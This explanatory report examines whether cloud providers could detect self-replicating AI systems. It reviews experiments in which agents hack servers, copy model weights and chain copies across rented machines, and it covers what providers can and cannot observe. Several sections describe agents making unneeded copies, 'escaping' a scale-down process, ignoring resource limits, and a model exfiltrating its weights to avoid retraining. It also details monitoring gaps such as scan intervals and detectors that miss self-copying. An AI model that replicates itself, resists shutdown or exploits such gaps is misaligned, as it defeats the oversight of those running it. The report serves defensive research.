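# Monitoring cloud providers for signs of a self-replicating AI system

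## What is a self-replicating AI system, and why would it need a cloud provider?

A self-replicating AI system is software built around an AI model that can set up a working copy of itself on another computer without a person supervising it. Ordinary computer worms have copied themselves between machines for decades by following a fixed script, but a self-replicating AI system can adapt its approach to each new machine. It also needs much more computing power. The larger AI models run only on expensive specialised chips, many of which are in the data centres of cloud providers, companies that rent out computing on machines they control. A provider might therefore be able to notice a copy running on its hardware and turn it off.

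The models in question are large language models, which take in text and produce text. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Running the model to get output is called inference. To let a model act on a computer, a developer adds a program called a harness, which carries out the commands the model writes and feeds the results back to it. The model and harness together are called an agent.

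A self-replicating AI system makes running copies of itself, called replicas. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines self-replication strictly. The agent must deploy a complete, functional copy of itself on other machines or clusters without human supervision, including its weights, application code and runtime (the supporting software that lets the code run). *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same wording.

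The condition about supervision distinguishes a self-replicating AI system from ordinary business software, which also starts extra copies of a model server when traffic rises. That copying isn't a concern because it follows rules an engineer wrote. An outsider can't tell just by inspecting the machine whether a person or the AI system decided to make the copy.

The definition covers both an agent that a person deliberately releases to copy itself and an agent that starts copying itself on its own initiative, a distinction Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) draw in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. In the second case, an agent built on a leading commercial model would first have to steal or recreate the model's weights, which the developer keeps private. Once a replica is running on a server, though, the two cases could look much alike to the server's owner.

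### Systems that carry their weights and agents that do not

A weight-carrying system copies its own weights to the machines it spreads to and runs its own inference there. The obvious candidates are open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that ran open-weight models on the machines it had compromised. They point out that such a worm doesn't need a commercial AI platform, so a model company's usual controls, such as refusing requests or limiting how many a customer may send, don't apply.

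An API-dependent agent has much less data to copy. Its harness and instructions can move to a new machine, but its reasoning still happens on a model company's servers, which it reaches over an API (the interface through which outside programs send requests to a model). *Personality self-replicators*, an essay published on the Alignment Forum in 2026, describes the risk using OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework. The files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another total about 50 KB of text. The essay compares this with roughly 1 TB for the weights of a 500-billion-parameter model, about twenty million times as much. Over a slow home connection of 10 megabits per second, the text files would take a fraction of a second to upload, and the weights a little over nine days.

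On the strict definition, an API-dependent agent does not replicate itself, because the weights stay where they were. It still matters for monitoring because it can multiply across rented machines and is easier to build than a system that carries its own weights. The two also leave different traces. The model company receives every request an API-dependent agent makes and can cut off the account behind them. The company hosting the agent sees only a small server exchanging modest amounts of data with a model company, or in the essay's words "just another cloud-hosted web app that makes LLM calls". When a system carries its own weights, the model's developer may see nothing, but the host can see a large file arriving on its network and an expensive chip in use.

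The line between the two is not fixed, because an API-dependent agent can switch to another company's model or to an open-weight one that it runs itself. Air and colleagues tested an intermediate case. The commercial models they used, Claude and GPT, had no access to their own weights, so the researchers gave them the weights of Qwen, an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, to install on the target. An agent that did this outside an experiment would leave traces with a model company while it installed the copy, and afterwards only with whoever hosted the copy.

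### What a replica needs

A weight-carrying replica needs a machine with enough memory on its AI chips and enough disk space for the weights. It needs the weights, either from the machine it came from or from a public download site. It also needs an inference server, which is the program that loads the weights and answers requests, as well as the harness and the instructions that tell the agent what to do. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, the largest Qwen model was about 119 GB and ran on two H100s, Nvidia data-centre chips with 80 GB of memory each.

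The replica also needs a network connection. A weight-carrying replica needs a lot of bandwidth once, to receive the weights. After that, it can reason offline and uses the network only for whatever it is trying to do. An API-dependent agent needs very little bandwidth, but it can never go offline for long because every step of its reasoning is a request to someone else's computer.

Then somebody has to provide the machine, and there are three routes to one.

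The first way to get computing power is to rent it. Air and colleagues put the price of renting two H100s at $5 to $8 an hour, which comes to about $3,600 to $5,800 for a month of continuous use. Their smaller Qwen models needed only one A100, an older Nvidia chip, at $1 to $2 an hour. An API-dependent agent needs no AI chip, and *Personality self-replicators* lists several free hosting plans that should be enough to run one, although someone still has to pay for the model.

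The second route is to use an account that belongs to someone else. In the essay's harmless example, a user asks her agent to copy itself, and while she sleeps it uses her login at DigitalOcean, a cloud provider, to create a server. If the login were stolen, the provider would see much the same thing, an order for one more machine from the account of a real customer with a payment history.

The third is to compromise a server that someone else is already running. The system then pays no rent and opens no new account for a provider to examine, but it has to find a suitable server. Air and colleagues note that only a small fraction of the servers reachable from the internet have adequate AI chips, and they think finding vulnerable ones among these is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. In their own tests, they used deliberately easy targets and told the agent where to look.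 If the server is in a company's own building, no cloud provider is involved, so none will see the compromise.

A machine that can't run a model may still be useful to such a system. Guan and colleagues' worm ran its models on some compromised machines and could use others just to extend its reach.

### Which models need data-centre hardware

The memory that a model needs follows from two numbers, how many parameters it has and how many bits each parameter occupies. There are eight bits in a byte, so

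memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

Developers commonly release weights at 16 bits per parameter, so a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 70 × 16 ÷ 8 = 140 GB. Rounding each weight to 4 bits, a form of compression called quantisation, reduces this to 35 GB, usually with some loss of quality. Air and colleagues report 119 GB for a model with 122 billion parameters, which is just under 8 bits per parameter.

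The table applies the formula to models of different sizes. The sizes of Gemma, GLM and Kimi come from Liu and colleagues, who tested open models with 27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Memory at 16 bits | 80 GB chips at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | 80 GB chips at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 27 | 54 GB | 1 | 13.5 GB | 1 |
| 70-billion-parameter model | 70 | 140 GB | 2 | 35 GB | 1 |
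| Qwen3.5 (122B version) | 122 | 244 GB | 4 | 61 GB | 1 |
| GLM-4.7 | 358 | 716 GB | 9 | 179 GB | 3 |
| 744-billion-parameter model | 744 | 1,488 GB | 19 | 372 GB | 5 |
| Kimi K2 | 1,000 | 2,000 GB | 25 | 500 GB | 7 |

These figures cover only the weights. A running model also needs memory for the text it is working on, so the real requirement is somewhat higher. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each word they produce, which makes them faster but does little to reduce the memory they need. The Qwen model in the table uses about 10 billion of its 122 billion parameters at a time, but the rest must still be in memory.

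A standard AI server has eight chips, which at 80 GB of memory each gives 640 GB in total. A model with 744 billion parameters fits if it is stored at 4 bits per parameter, which takes 372 GB, but not at 8 bits, which takes 744 GB. So a replica of one of the largest open models needs at least most of an eight-chip server, which is data-centre equipment that few people have at home.

Smaller models can run on consumer graphics cards. Air and colleagues cite 40 billion parameters as the limit for the current generation of cards, and two of the models that replicated in their tests are below it. A 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter can run on one data-centre chip or on several consumer cards working together. A computer can also keep part of a model in its ordinary memory, but the model then runs much more slowly.

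So only the larger systems that carry their own weights need a data centre, and even those could in principle use one that belongs to a university or a private firm. The others don't need a cloud provider, but one is still very convenient because it lets them rent a machine within minutes without buying hardware first.

### How renting works

Cloud computing is convenient partly because customers can obtain computing automatically, without dealing with anyone at the provider. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), the standard definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists this "on-demand self-service" as the first essential characteristic of a cloud. As a result, a program with a valid login can rent a machine as easily as a person can.

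The customer first opens an account, giving contact details and usually a means of payment. Some providers also verify the customer's identity, as banks do, through a know-your-customer (KYC) check. The customer, or the customer's software, then sends a request to the control plane, the provider's interface for creating, changing and deleting machines. The control plane logs the request, finds free hardware, starts the machine and begins charging for it. The customer can then install almost anything on the machine. Mell and Grance call this arrangement infrastructure as a service, in which the customer controls the operating system, storage and applications while the provider controls the underlying infrastructure.

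Customers most often rent a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system that may share a physical server with others. The provider's software, called a hypervisor, keeps these machines separate. Customers can also rent a bare-metal server, which is a whole physical machine without the provider's hypervisor. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing Through the Cloud* that a bare-metal customer is responsible for all the software but that the provider still controls the network. A container is lighter than either type of machine because it packages only a program and the files it needs, and shares the operating system of the machine it runs on. One rented machine can therefore hold many containers that the provider did not create and may not know about.

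Several kinds of company rent out AI chips. The large cloud providers, or hyperscalers, include Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, and sell every kind of computing to a very broad customer base. Neoclouds are smaller and mainly rent out AI chips. One of them, Hyperstack, supplied one of the machines in Air and colleagues' experiments. A GPU marketplace lets many separate owners rent out their graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that most AI models run on. The provider's role may then be split, with the marketplace holding the account and payment details while someone else, possibly in another country, owns the machine.

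### Why the provider, and not only the developer

The argument for asking cloud providers to watch for such a system is that they control the hardware. A provider owns or operates the machines, has to measure their use to bill customers, and can switch them off. Heim and colleagues argue that providers could therefore keep records, verify what customers tell regulators, and enforce rules on customers. They mention a "computer worm-like AI system" as something a provider might disable.

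They are more cautious about how a provider would recognise one. Closing a customer's account is routine, but they judged that a provider could not single out a particular model for shutdown unless it could look at the customer's code or data. A provider ordinarily works from telemetry (measurements such as chip load, power and network volume) and from flow records, which show which addresses exchanged data, how much and when, but not the content. Confidential computing prevents direct inspection by using hardware to keep a customer's code and data unreadable to the provider while in use. Heim and colleagues hope it could also let customers prove facts about their work without revealing the rest.

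Their proposal also had a different target, a small number of companies whose workloads cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. The authors think a provider could probably identify training or inference on that scale from information it already has. A replica on two rented chips costs a few dollars an hour, and a provider's ability to spot the large workloads is not much evidence that it can spot one this small.

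A model's developer, by contrast, can read the requests and replies when the model runs on the developer's own servers, subject to its privacy commitments, so it has far better evidence of what an agent is doing. But it doesn't control the machine where the agent's program runs. If the developer blocks the agent's access to the model, the program stays in place and can try another model. Once the developer has published a model's weights, it also cannot shut down copies running elsewhere.

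Sometimes one company both develops models and rents out servers. Google does, and Microsoft and Amazon have close partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic respectively. Such a company could in principle match an agent's requests to a model with the rented server that sends them, which neither an independent host nor an independent developer can do alone. Heim and colleagues see a drawback when the AI system is the company's own, because the company would be monitoring itself. For such cases, they suggest whistleblower schemes or direct inspection by a regulator.

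## How well can AI systems copy themselves today?

In laboratory tests, AI agents can already copy a complete model onto another computer and start it there without help. The best agent in the experiments by Air and colleagues broke into a weakly protected server and set up a working model on it in 81% of its attempts. But most of the evidence is about installing a copy on a machine the agent can already reach. Nobody has published a test in which an agent had to get a machine from a real provider and keep it while somebody tried to catch the copy.

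### Tests of the separate steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, developed RepliBench (2025), a benchmark that divides self-replication into 20 groups of tasks. These cover obtaining model weights and computing power, installing a copy, and keeping access to the machine afterwards. Some tasks are directly relevant to cloud providers, such as buying computing power from one and passing the know-your-customer checks that financial services require.

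Scores have risen quickly. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 of the 20 task groups, and by summer 2025 two models had exceeded 60%. Air and colleagues cite a score above 50% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 15 of the 20 groups, but they count a task as passed if the model succeeds in even one of ten tries. If the tries are independent, a model that succeeds in 7% of tries at each task would also score above 50%.

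AISI scores the tasks one at a time, but a real system would have to complete several in a row without being noticed. An agent with a 60% chance of success at each of four steps would have only about a 13% chance of completing all four (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). The best models did well at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install a copy and keep control of the machine. This makes a cloud provider's job harder, because the models are strongest at the sign-up stage, where the provider could most easily turn a customer away. AISI warns that the tasks are simplified versions of the real actions and that success on them doesn't guarantee success in the real world.

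### Copying to a machine within reach

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole process under easier conditions. Their first paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), covered two open-weight models. BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* reports success rates of 50% for a Llama model from Meta and 90% for a Qwen model from Alibaba, or five and nine successes in ten trials. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self replicating red*, called the task "rather trivial". The agent copied itself to another file system in about 30 steps, most of which language models were already known to do well, such as writing code and typing commands.

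In a much larger follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models with ten trials each. They told the agent to replicate itself but not how. It had to work out what it was made of, transfer its code and weights to the target, install any missing software and start both the model and the agent program. A trial counted as a success only if both then answered requests.

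Eleven of the 32 systems copied themselves at least once. Larger models tended to succeed more often, from 10% of trials for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion. The count of eleven therefore includes both a system that succeeded once in ten trials and one that succeeded seven times.

Pan and colleagues define self-replication as copying to a device the system can already access, so the agent did not have to find or pay for a machine. It had to copy itself into a container, and the whole test ran on one physical server. They mainly used open-weight models because a copy of a commercial agent would still have depended on the developer's API.

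They also report successes in harder scenarios. In one, an agent working on an unrelated task found signs that people meant to shut it down, and copied itself without being told to. In the main test, though, the agents were told to copy themselves, so the results are little evidence of what an agent would do on its own initiative.

### Copying that nobody asked for

Zhang and colleagues at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested more directly whether agents would copy themselves on their own initiative. They put 21 agents in charge of a service on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines on which software starts and stops containers as needed. The instructions never mentioned replication. In the first scenario, the agent had to fix an overloaded service, which it could do by starting more copies of itself.

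The researchers counted how often an agent made more copies than the job needed, and called this the overuse rate. Qwen2.5 72B and Claude Sonnet 4 had the same success rate, since both fixed the overload in all ten trials. But Claude made 20 copies in total and never exceeded the requirement, while Qwen made 66 and exceeded it every time.

In the second scenario, an automated process kept scaling down services to save resources, and the agent had to keep its own service available. Claude Sonnet 4's overuse rate rose from 0% to 90%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose from 0% to 70%. In 70% of trials, Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up a new, separate deployment that the scaling-down process didn't touch, which Zhang and colleagues describe as an escape.

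It is debatable how much of this is self-preservation. The prompt told the agent to take "appropriate measures to ensure uninterrupted service availability", and the researchers' scoring counts the new deployment as completing the task. An agent with no concern for its own survival might do the same thing to follow its instructions. The overuse rate is better evidence of a problem, since nobody needed the extra copies.

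In a variation on the first scenario, the researchers told the agents not to consume any cluster resources, and OpenAI's o4-mini went from replicating in 90% of trials to 20%. When they added that a failed agent would face shutdown, the figure rose to 30%. They call this a concerning tendency to disregard constraints, but with ten trials the increase amounts to one trial. They also write that the Claude models stopped replicating altogether, although their table shows Claude Sonnet 4 still replicating in every trial.

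The agents did very little of the copying themselves. An agent could send the cluster one scaling command, and Kubernetes would create the copies. The commercial models also ran outside the cluster, so their copies weren't full replicas but API-dependent agents multiplying with a valid login, roughly as in *Personality self-replicators*.

### Breaking in first

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research added the step that the Fudan tests left out. Their agent had to find a flaw in a web application, use it to extract a login for the server, copy the model to that server and get the copy running. The table gives results for eight of the models they tested, all against the same target. The researchers calculated success only over runs in which the model agreed to the task, so the last column adds the rate over all runs.

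| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success without refusals | Success over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
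| Qwen3.6 27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so the rise from 6% to 81% took nine months. The improvement was in the ordinary technical work of moving a very large file and setting up the software to run it, which AISI had also found to be the weak point. Better hacking explains almost none of the rise, since Opus 4 already gained full control of the server in all 36 runs. However, Opus 4 got the weights across in only eight of those runs and had a working model in two, while Opus 4.6 got the weights across in 35 of its 36 runs.

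Opus 4.6's 81% success rate is for installing Qwen's weights rather than its own. The model it left behind was weaker, with a success rate of 19%. Only the open-weight models copied themselves, and Air and colleagues present the commercial models' results as a guide to what open-weight models may do once they catch up.

The researchers then tested whether a copy could make further copies. Qwen3.5 122B succeeded 19% of the time against the first target, 9% against the second and 6% against the third. Each target had a different kind of flaw. If the steps were independent, all three would succeed in a row about once in a thousand attempts. A system that could keep retrying would succeed more often.

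The smaller Qwen3.6 27B completed such a run across four rented machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers had set up each machine so that a fixed name led to the next target. They gave the agent on the first machine one prompt and did not intervene again. The agent broke into the next machine, transferred its weights and program, and started a new copy with the same prompt, which then repeated the process. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy was still working when the researchers ended the test. This one completed chain shows that such copying is possible, but not how often it would work.

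The targets had none of the usual protections, and each stored its server login where the application could reach it, which Air and colleagues concede is rare in practice. Outside experts also objected in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably look suspicious. That seems right for an ordinary office network, but it is less convincing for a provider that rents out AI chips, where customers move files of that size all the time.

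The worm that Guan and colleagues built needed only a model small enough to run on a single AI chip. According to an overview on their research group's site, CleverHans, compromised machines too weak to run the model sent their requests to others that had a suitable chip.

### Copying to cheap devices

In a study dated 12 October 2026, Anthropic, which develops Claude, examined whether a self-replicating AI system could do without data centres. It looked at small open-weight models and poorly secured household electronics. The study consisted of several separate demonstrations, according to the fullest account, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*.

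In a test on unfamiliar hardware, Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, set up an inference server on eight of nine types of machine, ranging from small Nvidia boards and Apple computers to data-centre chips from Google and AMD. When copies of the model passed notes to their successors, the success rate of the set-up rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech report on the study.

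In another demonstration, the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google across 15 unbranded Android television boxes, which cost about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, or about 34,000 a day.

The demonstration closest to self-replication used eight machines on Google Cloud, each imitating an Android device with its debugging port open to anyone. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, spread through all eight in four of five trials and reached seven in the other. It installed Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model, on each device instead of copying itself. GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the imitation devices couldn't hold it. No other open-weight model in the tests completed the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. Stronger models could also complete the sequence, according to *AI models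 may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

Only models too big for the devices could complete the sequence. Anthropic expects this to change soon. Extending the past trend in a general index of AI capability, it projected that a model of about 30 billion parameters could reach the necessary level by the end of 2026. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates models for AI developers and governments, said he would have guessed the following summer. Both are guesses about general ability, and a more capable model would still be slow on a television box. Anthropic estimates, according to Tom's Hardware, that the 9-billion-parameter model running at the speed of the boxes would need 28 to 51 hours to set up inference. On data-centre chips, Air and colleagues' agents finished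 an entire replication in 30 to 60 minutes.

Michael Bailey, who studies internet worms at Georgia Tech, objected to the word "self-replicating". He told Engadget that splitting a model between devices is "not full propagation", that the break-in was trivial, and that the network was an imitation. He expects a real system to look more like existing malware, which puts a small program on each device and takes instructions from elsewhere. He thinks self-replicating models are coming, but that they will mostly make attacks cheaper and that the right defences are familiar ones, such as patching devices and using good passwords.

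Bailey is right about the definition, since GLM-5.2 never copied its own weights. But cloud providers are no less important under his alternative. If thousands of weak devices take instructions from one capable model, a model as large as GLM-5.2 still needs data-centre hardware to run.

The study's numbers also suggest that a replicator would do much better in a data centre. Anthropic estimated that a fleet the size of Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices, would have roughly the computing power of 40 H100 chips if every 15 devices shared one Gemma model. Renting 40 H100s would cost $100 to $160 an hour at the prices Air and colleagues give. Household devices are attractive because they cost the system nothing and no cloud provider is watching them.

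### Who supplied the machines, and who was watching

The experiments differ in how the agent obtained its machines and what obstacles it faced, which are the important details for a cloud provider.

| Experiment | How the agent got the machine | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, RepliBench | It bought computing, in a simplified version of the real task | No defender described |
| Pan and colleagues | Researchers gave it access to a container on the same server | No defender in the basic test |
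| Zhang and colleagues | Researchers gave it access to a cluster | An automated process removed copies in one scenario, but only to save resources |
| Air and colleagues | Researchers supplied the servers, and the agent broke in | No firewall, rate limits or intrusion detection |
| Anthropic | Researchers set up eight machines on Google Cloud, and the agent entered by an open port | No test of real security controls |

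Only RepliBench had the agent obtain a machine as a customer would, and it tested that step separately from the rest of the process. An agent that does well on each step might still fail when a real provider asks for a document or declines a card, but no published result shows whether it would.

Air and colleagues' international chain came closest to exposing a self-replicating system to real cloud providers. Three companies hosted the four machines, and the paper mentions no alarm from any of the companies. This was a weak test of their monitoring, because the researchers were paying customers attacking their own machines and the paper mentions no arrangement for the companies to look for the agent.

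### Has it happened outside a test?

None of the groups that ran these experiments reports a confirmed case of an AI system replicating outside a test. According to Centrum.cz, Anthropic acknowledges that it has not publicly shown a replicator spreading among real consumer devices. AISI wrote in December 2025 that evidence of current models replicating themselves outside controlled environments was limited. It had also found no evidence of models trying to do so spontaneously, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

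AISI made its statement before the summer of 2026, when developers disclosed that agents under evaluation had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* reports that Claude did not copy itself out of the test environment in any of the cases involving its models.

One possible reason is that current models rarely try to copy themselves. Air and colleagues think that today's systems may lack any lasting drive to replicate, though models have made attempts when an experiment gave them a motive. They cite Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control group. Even if models lack a motive, a person could release a self-replicating system on purpose. Every model that copied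 itself in Air and colleagues' tests is free to download, and so are the agent programs that ran them.

The lack of confirmed cases is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because no cloud provider has published results from a detector built to find self-replicating AI systems. A replica that paid its bills and drew no complaints could have run on rented hardware without anyone reporting it.

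## What can a cloud provider see of its customers' machines?

A cloud provider knows who pays for a machine, what hardware the customer ordered, how long the hardware has run and how much data has gone in and out. It normally doesn't read the customer's programs, files or prompts, either because it has promised not to or because it has built its systems so that it can't. A provider would therefore usually have records of a replica, but would have trouble telling it apart from a language model run by any other customer.

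Heim and colleagues describe in detail what providers collect. They drew on the privacy policies of six companies, from Amazon, Google and Microsoft to small firms such as FluidStack, and on six interviews with commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. Providers may have changed their practices since then.

### What the provider has by default

The account record typically holds a name, email address, phone number and payment details, and sometimes a tax number or an identity document. It also holds the IP address, time zone and type of device the customer logs in from. Heim and colleagues warn that a customer can falsify much of this. If someone has stolen the login, the details may all be accurate but describe the account's owner rather than the person using it.

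Billing data is much harder to falsify because the provider measures it on its own equipment. It shows which hardware the customer had, for how long, and often how much data went in and out. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, contrast this with selling chips outright, where the seller can't monitor how the buyer uses them. But billing data only records quantities. Two H100s rented for a 30-day month are billed as 1,440 chip-hours whether the customer is a replica, a company running a chatbot or a student who left the machines on by mistake.

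The control-plane log also records the customer's actions. An entry can show which login requested a machine, when, and from what address. If an agent used its sleeping user's login to rent a server, as in the example from *Personality self-replicators*, the log would show the order but not whether the user or the agent had placed it. A system that breaks into running machines places no order for the log to record. In Air and colleagues' international chain, for example, the copying itself required no request to any control plane.

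Providers also measure power use and the traffic between servers, mainly to keep their equipment working. Some record how busy each AI chip's processing cores and memory are. These readings can help separate training from inference, since training tends to keep a chip steadily busy while the load from inference varies. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy, using a dataset of more than 3,000 jobs. In such studies, researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves on a small range of hardware, so accuracy could be lower in a commercial data centre. Even a perfect classifier of this kind would show only that a replica was running inference, as many other customers are.

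Counters inside a chip can provide more detail by recording how many calculations it performs at each level of numerical precision, which helps distinguish AI from scientific computing. Heim and colleagues call this an unusual amount of detail to collect on one customer, and think a provider would have to state clearly in its terms of service that it collects this data.

Flow records come from the network, which the provider controls even when it has no software on the customer's machine. They can show that 119 GB, the size of the largest Qwen model in Air and colleagues' tests, arrived from a particular address, but not that it was a model. Billing requires only traffic totals, so a provider that wants a record of each connection has to choose to keep one. Some copying never reaches the provider's network. Pan and colleagues had their agents copy themselves into a container on the same physical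 server, and flow records collected outside that server would not have included the transfer.

### What the provider normally can't read

A provider often stores its customers' disks on its own systems, along with disk images, which are saved copies that a customer can use to start more machines. The provider can see how large an image is and when it was copied. To find model weights or an agent's instructions, it would have to open the files, which normally requires the customer's permission. If the customer has encrypted the disk and holds the key, the provider may be unable to read the files. Searching a disk can also miss running programs, because a program can stay in memory after its file is deleted.

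The software inside the machine would be the most informative layer, since it includes the harness, the prompts and the commands the agent runs, but providers don't ordinarily collect data from it. According to Heim and colleagues, providers won't access customer data without permission unless they have to, either to keep their systems working or to comply with the law. A customer can allow more access by installing monitoring software or turning on a scanning service.

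The table compares these layers across five kinds of service. In a managed model service, the provider runs a model and the customer sends it requests. The entries for containers, managed services and marketplaces are inferences based on who operates each part, and companies may differ.

| Layer | Bare metal | Virtual machine | Container run by the provider | Managed model service | GPU marketplace |
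|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account and billing | Default | Default | Default | Default | Marketplace has it, machine owner may not |
| Control-plane log | Default, for whole servers | Default | Default | Default, for requests to the model | Marketplace has it |
| Chip load and power | Power by default, chip load difficult | Power by default, chip load at some providers | Same as virtual machine | Default, but many customers may share a chip | Machine owner can measure both |
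| Flow records | Available from the network | Available from the network | Available between servers, may miss traffic within one | Only traffic to and from the service | Machine owner or its network company |
| Stored disks and images | Consent, and local disks may be out of reach | Consent | Consent | Provider holds the model's files | Machine owner may have physical access |
| Software inside | Only if the customer installs monitoring | Consent | Consent, though the provider runs the operating system | Provider runs the model and handles prompts, subject to its privacy terms | Depends on the owner's set-up |

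A provider sees the least of a customer's software on a bare-metal server, but it can still switch the server off. On Amazon's bare-metal servers, a separate controller manages the main board through a private connection, according to AWS's *Passive communications design*. By contrast, the provider of a managed model service handles all the prompts but may not host the agent that sends them.

### From keeping records to checking them

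Heim and colleagues propose that cloud providers act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers. They had large AI developers in mind, but the roles also apply to a self-replicating system.

As a securer, a provider protects the models on its machines from theft, including theft of the private weights that a replica of a commercial model would need. Heim and colleagues judge that ordinary security is probably adequate against opportunistic attackers if the customer also meets its own security responsibilities, but not against well-resourced experts such as state-backed hacking groups.

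A record keeper stores information about customers and what they use, and a verifier checks that information. A verifier might confirm a customer's identity, or ask what the customer plans to run and compare the answer with the chip readings. An enforcer limits or withdraws access when a customer breaks the rules.

Heim and colleagues rate record keeping as highly feasible because providers already do much of it. But a provider can keep records without checking them, so it could have a replica's bill, machine order and power readings on file and still not notice the replica. The records would then be useful mainly after an incident, for tracing which accounts and machines were involved.

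### Scanning a virtual machine from outside

Some providers offer to scan inside customers' virtual machines. Google's VM Threat Detection reads a virtual machine's memory from the hypervisor. Because the hypervisor controls that memory, the scan doesn't depend on software inside the machine.

According to Google Cloud's *VM Threat Detection overview*, the scanner works while the machine keeps running. It collects the names of applications, how much processor time each one uses, information about the code being executed, and hashes of blocks of memory. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and identical data always gives the same hash. The scanner compares what it collects with the hashes and typical patterns of known cryptocurrency-mining software. If it finds a match, it tries to identify the program responsible and reports it.

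The scanner also checks the core of the operating system for tampering by comparing its fingerprints with those of an unaltered copy. It runs outside the machine, so malware inside has a harder time interfering with it.

Mining was a sensible first target. Google Cloud's *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection* cites a company report that found mining on 86% of compromised cloud machines. Mining programs also suit this method because many hijackers install the same recognisable software.

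A replica is harder to fingerprint. Its inference server may be the same free program that thousands of legitimate customers use, so a fingerprint of that program would match their machines too. A fingerprint of the agent's harness would be more specific, but somebody would first have to identify the harness as dangerous.

Google's scanner checks memory as soon as a machine is created, when the customer has had little time to install anything, and every 30 minutes after that. Air and colleagues' agents took 30 to 60 minutes to replicate, so at least one scan would normally fall within each attempt. The service also makes a temporary copy of each disk and scans it at least once a day. The three hops in the international chain took under three hours in total, so all three could fall between two daily scans. The disk scan examines executable files for known malware, but model weights are data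 that another program loads. Google describes no scanning of the separate memory on AI chips, where a running model usually keeps most of its weights.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) argues that typical commercial hypervisors give administrators full access to the system, whereas its own gives them only a restricted set of commands. AWS says no person or system has a mechanism to read a running machine's memory on its rental service EC2. In a presentation, AWS (2026) extended the claim to AI chips and added that its service terms include the restriction. If the claim is right, AWS couldn't copy Google's memory scanner without changing both its design and its promises to customers. However, a customer on Google's Enterprise security tier can have Google scan the disks of its AWS machines for malware.

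### Products that watch agents

Google also offers Agent Platform Threat Detection, which monitors AI agents that customers deploy on Agent Runtime, Google's managed hosting service for agents. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes a watcher process that starts within about a minute and collects information on the programs, scripts and software libraries the agent uses. A language-processing model examines scripts for malicious code. If the service finds nothing wrong, it discards the data.

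Several of the detectors would be relevant to self-replication because they look for an agent searching for passwords or private keys, running a tool that copies files to other machines, or trying to break out of its container. A second group checks logs, including those of the control plane, for activity such as an agent scanning a network or repeatedly attempting actions it has no permission to take. All of these detectors were in preview, Google's label for features it has not fully released, and Google rates many of the log-based findings as low severity.

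None of the listed detectors checks for an agent copying itself. The product is meant to detect attacks on agents, so it treats the agent mainly as something an intruder might take over. It also monitors only agents on Agent Runtime, so it would miss a replica carrying its own weights on an ordinary rented machine, or an API-dependent agent on another company's server.

Customers can turn off either product. Google turns on VM Threat Detection automatically for organisations on the Premium tier of Security Command Center, its security service. Agent Platform Threat Detection is also on by default, but Google Cloud's *Use Agent Platform Threat Detection* explains that the customer must first enable a separate interface on each project it wants monitored. The customer can also disable individual detectors within that service.

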